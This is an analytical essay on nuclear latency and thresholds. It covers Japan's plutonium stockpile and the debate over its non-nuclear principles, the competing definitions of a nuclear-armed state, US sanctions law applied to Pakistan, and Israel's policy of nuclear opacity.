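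Meanwhile, four academics examined the question for the Cabinet Research Office. They reported in 1968 that Japan could make a few bombs without great technical or financial difficulty, and in 1970 that doing so would be politically unwise. The Union of Concerned Scientists has published their report and a confidential 1995 Defense Agency study that reviewed the options again. Albessard notes that none of the known government studies recommended a weapons programme, because each found that the disadvantages would outweigh the benefits.

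The secret record therefore supports Japan's public denial that it intended to build a bomb. Some officials privately valued having the option, though, and this occasionally showed in public. Prime ministers from Nobusuke Kishi in the 1950s to Shinzo Abe have said that Japan has the means to build nuclear weapons, and in 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the governing party's policy chief and the foreign minister both called for a debate about having them. Albessard suggests that such remarks may be aimed at the United States as much as at Japan's adversaries, since an ally worried about a Japanese bomb has reason to offer firmer guarantees, but he warns against reading too much into them.

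### Insurance or by-product

*Thinking the Unthinkable* (2005) says that Japan's plutonium stockpile exists "not by accident but design", as the result of a policy that senior politicians set in the late 1960s. Samuels and Schoff, specialists on Japanese security, make a more careful case that Japan has hedged, and they record some disagreement among their colleagues. Mike Mochizuki thought it made sense for Japan to retain at least a latent capability. Llewelyn Hughes rejected the word "hedging" but thought Japan could overcome the formal barriers to a bomb.

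The best evidence for this reading is the 1969 paper, because senior officials wrote it to guide policy and it recommends the potential for its own sake. Japan's persistence with reprocessing also looks suspicious, because it has continued for decades even though using the plutonium in ordinary reactors is uneconomic. By 2013 the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan had cost about $22 billion, nearly three times its budget, and had not entered regular operation.

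Energy policy can explain most of this without a hidden military purpose. Japan imports nearly all its fuel, and after the oil crises of the 1970s its planners hoped to build fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume but need plutonium to start. The breeders never reached commercial scale, and Japan turned to using MOX in ordinary reactors as a stopgap. The Fukushima accident of 2011 then led to the shutdown of nearly all the country's reactors, including those that were supposed to burn MOX.

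Stopping reprocessing would have been the obvious response, but Acton shows why governments found it so difficult. About 3,000 tonnes of spent fuel were waiting at the village of Rokkasho. To get permission to send it there, the authorities had promised the village and the surrounding prefecture of Aomori that all of it would leave if Japan ever abandoned reprocessing, and no one had anywhere else to put it. Aomori's governor also controlled the ports through which nuclear waste from the British and French contracts had to return. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda's government seriously considered ending the project in 2012 but backed down under these pressures. The law was a further obstacle because it barred power companies from using the money set aside for spent fuel to bury it without reprocessing.

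The size and location of the stock also fit this explanation better. A hedger needs perhaps a few hundred kilograms of plutonium under its own control, preferably weapon-grade. Japan has over 44 tonnes of reactor-grade material and keeps more than three quarters of it in Europe. It once held several hundred kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, of American and British origin, at a research facility in Tokai. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Security Deficiency* recounts that the Obama administration, worried about theft, pressed Japan to send this plutonium to the United States. Japan did so in 2016. Albessard adds that Japan has not fully mastered detonation, weapons metallurgy or miniaturisation, which a determined hedger would presumably have worked on.

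Energy policy and local politics probably produced the plutonium, and some officials were probably content to have the weapons option it gave them. The evidence that officials wanted this option is strong for the 1960s but thin afterwards. Albessard judges it impossible to prove a coordinated latency strategy at the highest levels. Disproving one would be about as hard, because a government hedging this way would need to do very little beyond what it was already doing for its power companies.

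### Rokkasho and the three principles in 2026

The stockpile may soon start growing again. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects construction at Rokkasho to finish by March 2027 and the plant to recover up to 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in financial year 2027 and up to 1.4 tonnes in 2028. A neighbouring plant that will turn the plutonium into fuel is not due to begin production until financial year 2030. The power companies plan to use 0.7 tonnes in each of financial years 2026 and 2027, and none in 2028. On these plans, the total would fall to 43.6 tonnes by March 2028 and could reach 45.0 tonnes a year later, which is more than it is now.

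The commission calls such an increase temporary and has asked the companies to keep it to a minimum, but Acton warned of it in 2015, when he urged Japan not to start Rokkasho until the fuel plant was ready. At full capacity, Rokkasho could separate about 8 tonnes a year, or 1,000 significant quantities. The pressure to open it still comes mostly from a shortage of spent-fuel storage. Only 15 of Japan's 54 pre-Fukushima reactors had restarted by June 2026, and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the spent-fuel pools at three power stations will be full within five years.

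The three non-nuclear principles are now also under debate. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had earlier called the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan unrealistic, and that November she declined to confirm that a review of the National Security Strategy would keep the principles. In December one of her advisers told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons of its own. By October 2026 she was telling parliament that her government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

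The most likely outcome is an exception. Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reports that the government may keep all three principles while stating that American nuclear weapons could enter Japan in an emergency. This would build on a foreign minister's 2010 remark that if Japan's safety ever depended on a port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide and then explain its decision to the public. A written exception would also resemble what Sato conceded privately in 1969. The final decision is due by the end of 2026. On 6 December the governing party's policy chief said he did not rule out the exception, and a Communist politician called it unacceptable, according to Lin's (2026) report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Local assemblies had sent parliament nearly 300 statements supporting the principles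 in the year to October. The public is more divided. In a Nikkei poll from late 2025, 46 per cent wanted to keep the principles as they were and 39 per cent wanted to revise the third.

The government is debating American weapons, and it has not proposed to change its promises not to make or possess Japanese ones. Still, its stated intentions have shifted more in a year than they had in decades, and the plutonium reports showed no sign of it. The total was 44.4 tonnes at the end of both 2024 and 2025. Japan's neighbours can be fairly confident that none of it has gone missing, because taking enough for a bomb would probably show up in the accounts, the seals or the camera footage. But a future cabinet could change its mind about the bomb without moving any plutonium, and these checks would not detect that.

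## When a state counts as nuclear-armed

Japan is very nearly a nuclear-armed state by one definition that officials have used. Hymans (2010) recalls in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* that Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA until 2009, routinely described countries with a significant quantity of fissile material as "virtual" nuclear-weapon states. Japan has more than a thousand such quantities on its own soil. It is nowhere near nuclear-armed by the NPT's definition, because it has never exploded a nuclear device. There are at least three other definitions, and governments have often preferred the one that gave them the answer they needed.

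### Where the line could go

The earliest point at which a state might count as nuclear-armed is when it has enough material for one bomb. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, and two co-authors argued for this threshold in 1979, reasoning that a government able to have a usable bomb within days or hours could threaten its neighbours just as a nuclear power could, so in practice it already had one. Henry Sokolski, a non-proliferation advocate, and his colleagues later proposed a similar reading of the NPT, under which the treaty forbids its non-nuclear members to hold a significant quantity of bomb material, or even to run plants that could produce that much quickly.

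The next candidate is a full set of unassembled parts. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, came close to describing this stage in 2024, when he compared his country's nuclear work to having made a car's engine and gearbox (Levite and Dalton, *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*). The candidate after that is an assembled device, which outsiders can hardly distinguish from the unassembled parts. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) quotes the former US defense secretary Robert Gates admitting that he didn't know how anyone would verify that a state at the earlier stage had not assembled a weapon.

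A test is far easier to observe, and an announcement is easier still, but an announcement alone is poor evidence. A government can announce a bomb that does not work, or have working bombs without acknowledging them. Israel does the latter, while promising not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East.

### An explosion and a date

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967.

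Hymans traces the choice of an explosion as the criterion to the 1960s, when nearly everyone assumed that no state would field nuclear weapons without testing one first. All five existing nuclear powers had done so. The design of the Hiroshima bomb was untested, but the United States had exploded a different design in New Mexico three weeks earlier, and Hymans argues that without that test American leaders would not have been convinced that they had a bomb to use. Theories of deterrence supported the same assumption. A weapon that no enemy knows about deters nobody, so a state that had one would surely want to show it.

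The date in Article IX limited the treaty's nuclear-weapon states to a closed list of five. Without it, any state could have joined this privileged class by setting off a bomb, and the treaty would have rewarded what it was meant to prevent. A state that tests later may be nuclear-armed in fact, but it can never be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Mishra (2020), in *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, counts India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea in this position, and asks whether President Trump's willingness to meet the North Korean leader amounted to recognising his country's status.

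Article IX determines only which members have the privileges of nuclear-weapon states. The treaty bans all other members from manufacturing nuclear devices but doesn't define manufacturing. A member could therefore violate the ban years before a test, and lawyers could disagree about when the violation occurred.

### The case for the test, and its failures

Hymans thinks a nuclear test is still the best available criterion for calling a state nuclear-armed, mainly because an explosion of several kilotons is hard to dispute. The global network of sensors built to police the test-ban treaty also makes a secret test practically impossible. Estimates of a state's stock of fissile material are often guesswork. From 1993, American intelligence credited North Korea with one or two bombs based on plutonium the country had probably not yet separated, and its first test, in 2006, yielded less than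 a kiloton. Hymans and Gratias add that a government that judges other states by their fissile material encourages them to bluff.

Hymans also worries about how an earlier threshold would affect the states that crossed it. Leaders have held back from building the bomb partly because they see it as a momentous step with unpredictable consequences. If the rest of the world announced that Japan had become nuclear-armed by reprocessing fuel, others would already have made that decision for the Japanese government. And states with little competence might think that some smuggled uranium was enough to make them count as nuclear-armed.

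Using a nuclear test as the criterion obviously fails for Israel, which has apparently never carried one out. The criterion can also count a state as nuclear-armed too early, because a test shows that a design explodes, not that the armed forces have weapons they could use. Historically, yields below about 6 kilotons have also left experts doubting whether the device worked.

To deal with Israel, Hymans keeps the nuclear test as his criterion but adds an asterisk to some states that have not tested. He reasons that armed forces value surprise, so a programme run by soldiers is likelier to skip the test than one run by civilians. Of the ten states he counts as having crossed the line, all those with civilian programmes tested first, while at least three of the six with military programmes did. A state with a significant quantity and a military programme but no test would therefore count as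 non-nuclear, but with less than full confidence. Hymans calls the evidence tentative, and ten cases are very few for a rule like this.

The test gives some warning to an observer worried about a large, reliable arsenal, because engineers usually have months of work left after the first explosion. But the warning may come too late if the observer fears a single crude bomb in a crisis.

### India between two definitions

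For 24 years, India could be counted as either nuclear-armed or not. In October 1964, days after China's first test, the head of India's atomic energy commission, Homi Bhabha, said on the radio that fifty atomic bombs would cost only about $21 million. He also described the benign uses of peaceful nuclear explosives, and got the prime minister's permission to start designing them before he died 14 months later. Perkovich (2006) notes in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* that the United States, Canada and others helped India obtain the reactor, heavy water and reprocessing plant behind its first device.

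India exploded that device in May 1974. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied having a weapon. The phrase was less odd then than it sounds now, because the NPT itself promised non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful explosions carried out by the five nuclear powers. But the words "or other nuclear explosive device" in Article IX cover any such device, whatever its purpose, and a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. India therefore met the physical part of the definition, but more than seven years after the cutoff date. It had not broken the treaty, because it had never signed it.

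India's denial had some substance. The test's yield was disappointing, perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, and according to Hymans, India's nuclear scientists regarded another test as a "technical necessity" before the country could field weapons. In February 1984, nearly ten years after the explosion, the US State Department's intelligence bureau still judged that India had resisted internal pressure to build weapons. Throughout that decade, India would have counted as nuclear-armed under a standard based on testing, but not under one that required usable bombs.

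Other governments reacted more to the explosion than to the label. Countries that exported nuclear technology tightened their rules, and Pakistan, which was already seeking a bomb, became too impatient for the slow plutonium route it had planned.

In May 1998 India tested again, and this time the government declared the country a nuclear-weapon state. Hymans cites the analyst Ashley Tellis's view that India still needed at least another year of work before it could claim a force it could assemble in an emergency. The declaration also did not change India's position under the NPT, whose list of nuclear-weapon states had closed three decades earlier.

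### Four laws and four lines

For most of this period the United States had laws, each named after its sponsor, that penalised a state for crossing a specified line, usually by stopping aid. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) explains the Symington and Solarz amendments, and the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) covers the other two.

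| Amendment | What triggered the penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | Starting uranium enrichment for weapons outside the NPT | Carter stopped aid to Pakistan in 1979; Congress agreed to a five-year waiver in 1981 |
| Solarz (1985) | Illegally seeking bomb-related goods in the United States | Reagan applied it to Pakistan in January 1988 and waived it at once |
| Pressler (1985) | Possessing a nuclear explosive device (Pakistan only) | Presidents certified non-possession until 1989; aid stopped in October 1990 |
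| Glenn (as it applied in 1998) | Exploding a device | Clinton penalised India on 13 May 1998 and Pakistan on 30 May |

The Glenn amendment was the simplest to apply, because nobody disputed that the explosions had occurred. Clinton invoked it against India within two days of its first test. The Pressler amendment required the president to state in writing whether a condition that outsiders could not observe had been met.

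### Pakistan and the word "possess"

Pakistan wanted a bomb before India exploded one. Perkovich describes a meeting in January 1972 at which Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto reportedly told the country's nuclear scientists to produce a bomb within three years. Pakistan had lost its eastern half a month earlier, in a civil war and a war with India. In 1976 the engineer A. Q. Khan came home from the Netherlands with stolen designs for enrichment centrifuges, and Pakistan secretly built a plant at Kahuta. The discovery of the plant led to the aid cut-off of 1979.

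That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. Within weeks Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Chinese leaders that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for now, according to declassified documents in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The 1981 waiver let aid resume unless Pakistan tested a weapon, which in effect moved the US threshold from enriching uranium to exploding a device.

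American intelligence kept finding work that fell between the two. In 1982 Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres, shaped parts for a bomb, abroad. President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Zia conceded in conversation that the American information must be right, but in writing he called it a "total fabrication". The Express Tribune (2017) quotes his assurance to Reagan that "we neither possess nor have transmitted any designs" for weapon components. Walters reported that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met.

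Reagan then gave Zia a private list of limits. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a device, pass on the technology, violate IAEA safeguards, or reprocess fuel outside them. In 1984 Reagan added that enriching uranium above 5 per cent would be as serious as breaking those limits.

Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn proposed making aid to Pakistan conditional on certification that it neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its Senate allies won support for a weaker text. Under *22 USC 2375*, the president had to certify, in each year that military aid was to be given, that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* observes that the first condition was a matter of fact and the second was a matter of judgement, and argues that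 the wording favoured continued aid. Larry Pressler, one of the three Republican senators behind the new text, largely agrees. In an extract from his memoir published by Penguin India, he writes that he feels Cranston's version would have cut off aid sooner.

The law passed in August 1985. Over the next two years the evidence put more and more strain on its key word:

- In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency relayed a source's claim that Pakistan, with Chinese help, had "produced an atomic weapon" that October. The agency had received similar reports and was trying to confirm this one.
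- In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the White House that Pakistan was enriching uranium to levels high enough for one or more devices, and that Zia had "lied to us again".
- In July 1986 a State Department briefing book said that Kahuta, at full capacity, could make enough material for several devices a year. It also gave the department's assessment that Pakistan did not possess one. Reagan certified this in October. A newspaper article, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, reported the following week that intelligence showed dramatic recent progress towards a weapon.
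- In early 1987 Zia declared publicly that "Pakistan can build a bomb whenever it wishes".
- In July 1987 US Customs arrested Arshad Pervez, who was trying to buy special steel for centrifuges and beryllium for bombs. The next month a senior American diplomat told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent. Zia laughed this off and said the United States would have to accept his word.
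- On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez. On the same day Reagan informed Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

President George H. W. Bush signed the last certificate on 5 October 1989, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1989) repeats both of the law's conditions in one sentence. Dawn's *A leaf from history* recounts an American warning that Bush could not certify again unless Pakistan melted down its bomb cores, the shaped fissile material at the centre of a weapon. Pakistani officials told Gates, then a White House adviser, that they had not crossed the line. Gates answered that if something waddled and quacked like a duck, maybe it was a duck. Bush could not certify in October 1990, and the aid stopped.

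The warning shows how much depended on the wording. Pakistan could have kept all its weapon-grade uranium and come back into compliance by melting it into a different shape.

Pakistan responded to India's tests with its own on 28 and 30 May 1998. Its scientists needed the tests for technical as well as political reasons. Hymans and Gratias quote Samar Mubarakmand, a leading physicist in the programme, as saying that if Pakistan had been sure of its bomb, it would have acted "like the Israelis", and that the tests were a chance to validate the design. Pervez Musharraf, later Pakistan's president, said that the country had no operational weapons until about a year after the tests.

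The date Pakistan became nuclear-armed depends on the criterion. It was about 1986 if the criterion is fissile material, 1987 if it is what Perkovich calls a rudimentary weapon capability, 1990 under American law, 1998 if it is a nuclear test, and about 1999 by Musharraf's account. In 2010 Hymans thought Pakistan had probably fielded weapons before testing, which made it a second exception, alongside Israel, to the use of a test as the criterion. In 2013 he and Gratias concluded that it had not. That conclusion supports their defence of the test criterion, but it depends on counting only operational weapons. Perkovich believes the 1987 capability emboldened Pakistan to invest heavily in the Kashmir insurgency from 1989. If he is right, the bomb was affecting Pakistan's behaviour about a decade before the country would count as nuclear-armed under the test criterion.

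### When neither side wants the line crossed

A penalty meant to discourage a state from crossing the line also gives the state a reason to deny having crossed it, and to stop wherever that denial is easiest to defend. Zia promised repeatedly that he would not "embarrass" the United States. That promise was about publicity, so he could keep it while the centrifuges ran. In the spring of 1987 a senior State Department official warned that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross without breaking that pledge, although by then Zia had broken his more specific promises about enrichment several times.

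Cutting off aid would have hurt the United States as well as Pakistan, because it would have damaged the war effort in Afghanistan, which mattered more to the Reagan administration than Pakistan's bomb did. According to the Wilson Center, officials feared that if the Pakistanis told them the truth about their nuclear work, certification would become impossible. A government in that position has little reason to ask direct questions and good reason to adopt the narrowest reading of the law. Perkovich says the administration had even encouraged the Pressler amendment to deflect tougher sanctions.

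Other decisions fit the pattern. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) reports that an arms control official suspected the State Department of influencing the outcome of an earlier smuggling trial for fear of upsetting Pakistan, though the department's lawyers denied it. After the Pervez arrest, Adelman complained that the same lawyers might find a way around the Solarz amendment. Congressman James Leach blamed the law itself, which he thought put the administration "so much on the spot" that a national security waiver was almost inevitable.

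None of this proves that the certificates were false. The 1985 report of a finished weapon was unconfirmed, and nothing in the declassified papers shows an assembled Pakistani device before 1990. Reagan may well have been telling the literal truth each time, because Congress had agreed to ask him a very narrow question. Some non-proliferation officials still felt, as Perkovich puts it, that intelligence and truthfulness had been "contorted beyond recognition". The answer may have changed in 1990 because the Soviet withdrawal had removed the main reason to indulge Pakistan, but the discovery of bomb cores would have made another certificate much harder to defend even if the war had gone on.

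The certificates gave Congress the same yes-or-no answer every year from 1986 to 1989, while Pakistan went from enriching uranium above the agreed limit to having most or all of what it needed for a bomb. A member who read only the certificates would have missed that progress. An annual estimate of how long Pakistan would need to assemble a weapon would have revealed more and been harder to keep constant.

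### Whether the penalties slowed Pakistan

Defenders of the American approach can point out that Pakistan probably could have tested by the late 1980s but waited until 1998. When Reagan waived the Solarz penalties in January 1988, the White House said that Pakistan continued to honour crucial criteria, and not testing was one of them. The delay was a real disadvantage for Pakistan if its scientists were as unsure of their design as Mubarakmand suggests. The 1990 cut-off also kept Pakistan from receiving 28 F-16 aircraft, as Pressler reminded the Senate in the Congressional Record (1995). Some versions of the F-16 could carry nuclear weapons, and Indian leaders had worried since 1981 about Pakistan having both the aircraft and the bomb. Pressler argued that weakening his amendment for other foreign policy goals would damage the more important aim of stopping proliferation.

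A senator on the other side of the 1995 debate said the approach had not worked in five years, because it punished one party to a regional arms race and left India and China free to continue (GovInfo). Perkovich thinks the cut-off also did some harm, because Pakistanis saw that the United States had tolerated the programme while it needed them and punished them for it afterwards, and they lost what respect they had for the rules. Khan's network, which sold nuclear technology abroad, flourished in the same decade.

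The limits seem to have held better when others could easily see a violation. Pakistan broke the 5 per cent limit on enrichment, which only intelligence agencies could detect, and faced no penalty. It respected the limit on testing, which the whole world would have noticed, for as long as the aid lasted and for more than seven years afterwards. But American law does not fully explain that restraint. India was not testing either, and in 1979 Pakistan's foreign minister had apparently told American officials that the value of a nuclear capability lay in possessing it rather than using it. When India did test, Pakistan followed within 17 days, knowing that sanctions would come.

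Not all of the 1998 sanctions lasted. By the end of 1999 Congress had authorized the president to waive most of them for both countries, and the Congressional Research Service (1999) notes that a waiver would lapse if the country exploded another device. The United States had again moved its threshold for sanctions, this time to another test.

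## Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying

Since about 1970, Israel's leaders have generally neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, and American officials have generally declined to say in public what they believe. Israel's leaders have needed fewer false statements than Pakistan's, who told Washington that they had no bomb. American presidents repeated that claim to Congress from 1986 to 1989.

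Avner Cohen, a historian who has documented this policy for decades, calls it opacity. His *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) defines a state as opaque when its leaders have not acknowledged its nuclear weapons but the evidence for them is strong enough to affect how other countries think and behave. Such a state usually also avoids testing, makes no open nuclear threats and publishes no doctrine for using the weapons.

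Opacity depends on rivals believing that the state has a bomb. By contrast, if a state keeps its bomb secret, rivals don't know about it and so can't be deterred by it, and a single spy could ruin the policy. Opacity also differs from bluffing, in which rivals believe in a weapon that doesn't exist. A bluffer has to keep inspectors out so that they don't discover this, whereas Israel keeps them out because they would find real weapons.

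### Dimona and its visitors

Israel at first kept its nuclear program secret. In 1958 it began building a nuclear site near the desert town of Dimona with French help, and the United States did not work out the site's purpose until December 1960, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal* (2006). Israeli officials had claimed to Americans that they were building a textile factory, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounted in a 2022 article cited in NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran’s nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own*.

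A good aerial photograph could disprove the story that the site was a factory. On 21 December 1960, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that Israel was building a research reactor for peaceful purposes. This claim was much harder to disprove, because he admitted everything visible from the air and misled people only about the reactor's purpose. Within months, the CIA estimated that Israel could produce nuclear weapons before the end of the decade.

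American scientists visited Dimona about once a year from 1961 to 1969, as guests rather than inspectors. Their hosts never showed them the underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel. The July 1969 team reported that Israeli restrictions had made a full examination impossible. The US ambassador, Walworth Barbour, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir for another visit but did not get one. According to the National Security Archive (2006), the visiting scientists partly blamed their own government for being "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort" in which they could ask directly about weapons.

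The visits may have done more harm than good. Before President Lyndon Johnson met Prime Minister Levi Eshkol in January 1968, a State Department briefing paper cited them as grounds for being "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that Israel had not started a weapons programme. Israel had a nuclear device by 1967. The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT* reports that some people in the CIA had recognised since 1966 that Israel had everything it needed for one, but did not tell the State Department. Johnson heard the CIA's view in the summer of 1968. When his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, briefed him on Israel and the NPT that October, Rusk apparently still did not know of it. American officials were withholding this information from one another before they had any understanding with Israel about doing so.

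### What "introduce" means

Israel's standard statement was that it would not be the first power in the Middle East to introduce nuclear weapons. Shimon Peres, a senior defence official, used a version of it when President Kennedy questioned him in 1963, and a US-Israeli memorandum of 10 March 1965 made it formal. Officials could repeat it whatever was happening at Dimona, because "introduce" could mean building a bomb, deploying it, testing it or announcing it.

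The ambiguity became a practical problem in November 1968, when Israel was negotiating to buy 50 Phantom jets. Rusk and the Pentagon hoped to use the sale to get Israel to sign the NPT. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, led the talks with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Warnke's draft agreement included a way to verify the pledge, apparently by extending the American visits from Dimona to other research sites. Israel rejected any verification and appealed to the White House, which had Warnke's superiors tell him to drop the draft.

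Warnke then tried at least to establish what Israel was promising. On 12 November he and Rabin argued about what "introduction" and "nuclear weapons" meant. Rabin considered only a tested system to be a nuclear weapon, so a country that had not tested one had not introduced one. Warnke objected that the United States had used the Hiroshima bomb without testing it first. According to the National Security Archive, he had realised by the end of the session that Israel must already have untested devices.

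Rabin's definition resembled the NPT's, which also used an explosion as the test for a nuclear-weapon state. But it was also very convenient for Israel, because it would have let the country own any number of untested bombs without counting as having introduced nuclear weapons.

Rabin and Warnke settled the matter by exchanging letters, so that neither government had to endorse the other's terms. On 22 November Rabin repeated the old pledge and promised that Israel would not use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Warnke answered five days later, in a letter reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, that the United States would regard "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" as introducing them. Rabin then telephoned to make sure the letter did not commit Israel to this reading, and Warnke agreed to change a sentence.

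Israel got the jets without signing the treaty. The exchange is an unusually well-documented case of declaratory ambiguity. Both governments knew they disagreed about what the main word in the pledge meant, recorded the disagreement, and kept using the word.

### What Nixon and Meir agreed

In February 1969 Warnke warned the incoming defense secretary, Melvin Laird, about the Israeli programme in a memorandum called *Stopping the Introduction of Nuclear Weapons Into the Middle East*. He described the programme as "the single most dangerous phenomenon in an area dangerous enough without nuclear weapons". Laird agreed that the United States should try to stop it. In April Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret study of the options.

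In July, Kissinger told Nixon that he expected Israel to have 24 to 30 French missiles by the end of 1970, ten of them with nuclear warheads, according to The Washington Times (2009). He thought the Israelis "more likely than almost any other country" to use such weapons because their survival was under threat, as History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons* recounts. But he considered public knowledge of an Israeli bomb almost as dangerous as the bomb itself, since the Soviet Union might respond with a nuclear guarantee to Arab states. He therefore suggested that the minimum American aim might be to keep Israel's possession from becoming an established international fact.

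This aim was much easier to achieve than disarming Israel, and it did not require holding back the Phantoms. Nixon refused to hold them back, so two senior officials, Elliot Richardson and David Packard, had nothing to bargain with when they questioned Rabin on 29 July.

| What the Americans raised in July 1969 | What Israel had answered by February 1970 |
|---|---|
| Whether "not introduce" meant "not possess" | Israel will not become a nuclear power |
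| Whether Israel would sign the NPT | At first, a decision after the November election; then no |
| Israel's plans for strategic missiles | No deployment until 1972 |

*Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), Richardson's State Department report to Nixon on his October meeting with Rabin, shows that Richardson asked plainly for an assurance that Israel would not possess nuclear weapons and did not get one.

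Between the questions and the answers, Meir met Nixon at the White House on 26 September. Historians have no written record of their conversation. Officials who had to carry out the resulting policy asked for the minutes that winter, and Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen them. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test a weapon, declare one or make the programme visible in any other way, and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing her. Burr and Cohen (2014) write in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* that in doing so he overrode a near consensus among his senior officials.

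Kissinger then found wording to justify the decision. He was content with a private assurance that Israel would remain a non-nuclear state "as defined in the NPT". This would let the administration say for the record that it had Israel's word, and give it a "rationale for standing down". He told Nixon that the Israelis would in effect be privately accepting the treaty's key obligation. That description was generous to Israel, since the State Department had just advised Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb".

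In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the September conversation, Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. The White House ended the visits to Dimona but didn't tell the officials who arranged them. In June one of those officials was still trying to schedule the next visit.

### Who has to keep quiet

The understanding requires Israel not to test a weapon or acknowledge having one. Israel's military censor extends the ban on acknowledgment to the press, so Israeli journalists usually attribute what they write about the arsenal to foreign reports. The understanding also requires American officials not to confirm that the arsenal exists, because a statement from Israel's main ally would be nearly as hard to ignore as one from Israel.

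In return for neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons, Israel gets most of the deterrent value of an arsenal without pressure from Washington to give it up. The United States avoids having to either punish an ally or openly exempt it, including under its own sanctions laws.

Arab governments made no such promise and have often complained about Israel's weapons, but Israel's silence helps them too. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had threatened a preventive war if Israel built a bomb. An Israeli test would have forced his government to fight, start its own programme or back down in public. Without a test or an announcement, Egypt could treat the bomb's existence as unproven.

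The silence applies to people whose words would commit a government. In October 1975, for example, State Department officials discussed how to answer a congressman who had asked what the department knew about Israel's programme. The CIA was prepared to acknowledge that it believed Israel had produced nuclear weapons, but the State Department officials wanted to be far less definite, because such a statement, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact" and cause serious trouble in the Middle East and among allies.

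The New York Times reported in 1970 that American officials believed Israel had a nuclear bomb, and a formal estimate by the intelligence agencies reached the same conclusion in 1974. The State Department feared the consequences of officially confirming what newspapers had already reported, and it did not tell Congress.

### Why the leaks did not end it

Israel's policy survived a major leak because it did not depend on secrecy. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, gave the Sunday Times detailed evidence of the weapons programme, including photographs of weapon components. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison after a closed trial, which was strong indirect evidence that he had told the truth. The government still did not confirm what he had revealed, and no important foreign government insisted that it should. If anything, the photographs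 made the deterrent more credible, because Israel's enemies no longer had to rely on rumour.

Ehud Olmert's slip in December 2006 was potentially more serious because he was prime minister. In an interview with German television, he spoke of Iran "aspiring to have nuclear weapons, as America, France, Israel, Russia". His spokeswoman denied he had meant that Israel had or wanted such weapons. Six days before the interview, Robert Gates, who was about to become US defense secretary, had told the Senate that Iran was surrounded by nuclear powers, including "the Israelis to the west". In November 2023 an Israeli minister, Amichai Eliyahu, called dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza "one of the possibilities", and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings.

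Thirty members of Congress cited all of these episodes in a May 2026 letter released by the Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro (2026), and treated the Israeli statements as breaches of the country's policy of ambiguity. In a sense they were, but the policy could survive them because Olmert's office could retract a sentence and other governments could accept the retraction without believing it. Nobody can retract a nuclear test or a formal declaration, which is presumably why Nixon and Meir cared about those.

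The closest thing to an exception is a double flash of light that an American satellite detected over the southern oceans in September 1979. Many specialists think it was an Israeli test, but a panel appointed by the Carter administration judged that it was probably not a nuclear explosion. The dispute has never been settled, and Israel has never claimed responsibility.

### The rules for American officials

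The United States now has written rules for its side of the arrangement. In 2012 the Department of Energy issued a classification bulletin, WNP-136, on releasing information about the potential for an Israeli nuclear capability. The copy it later made public was almost entirely blacked out. Officials with security clearances who confirm classified information risk their jobs and possibly prosecution, so most will say nothing even about facts that anyone can look up.

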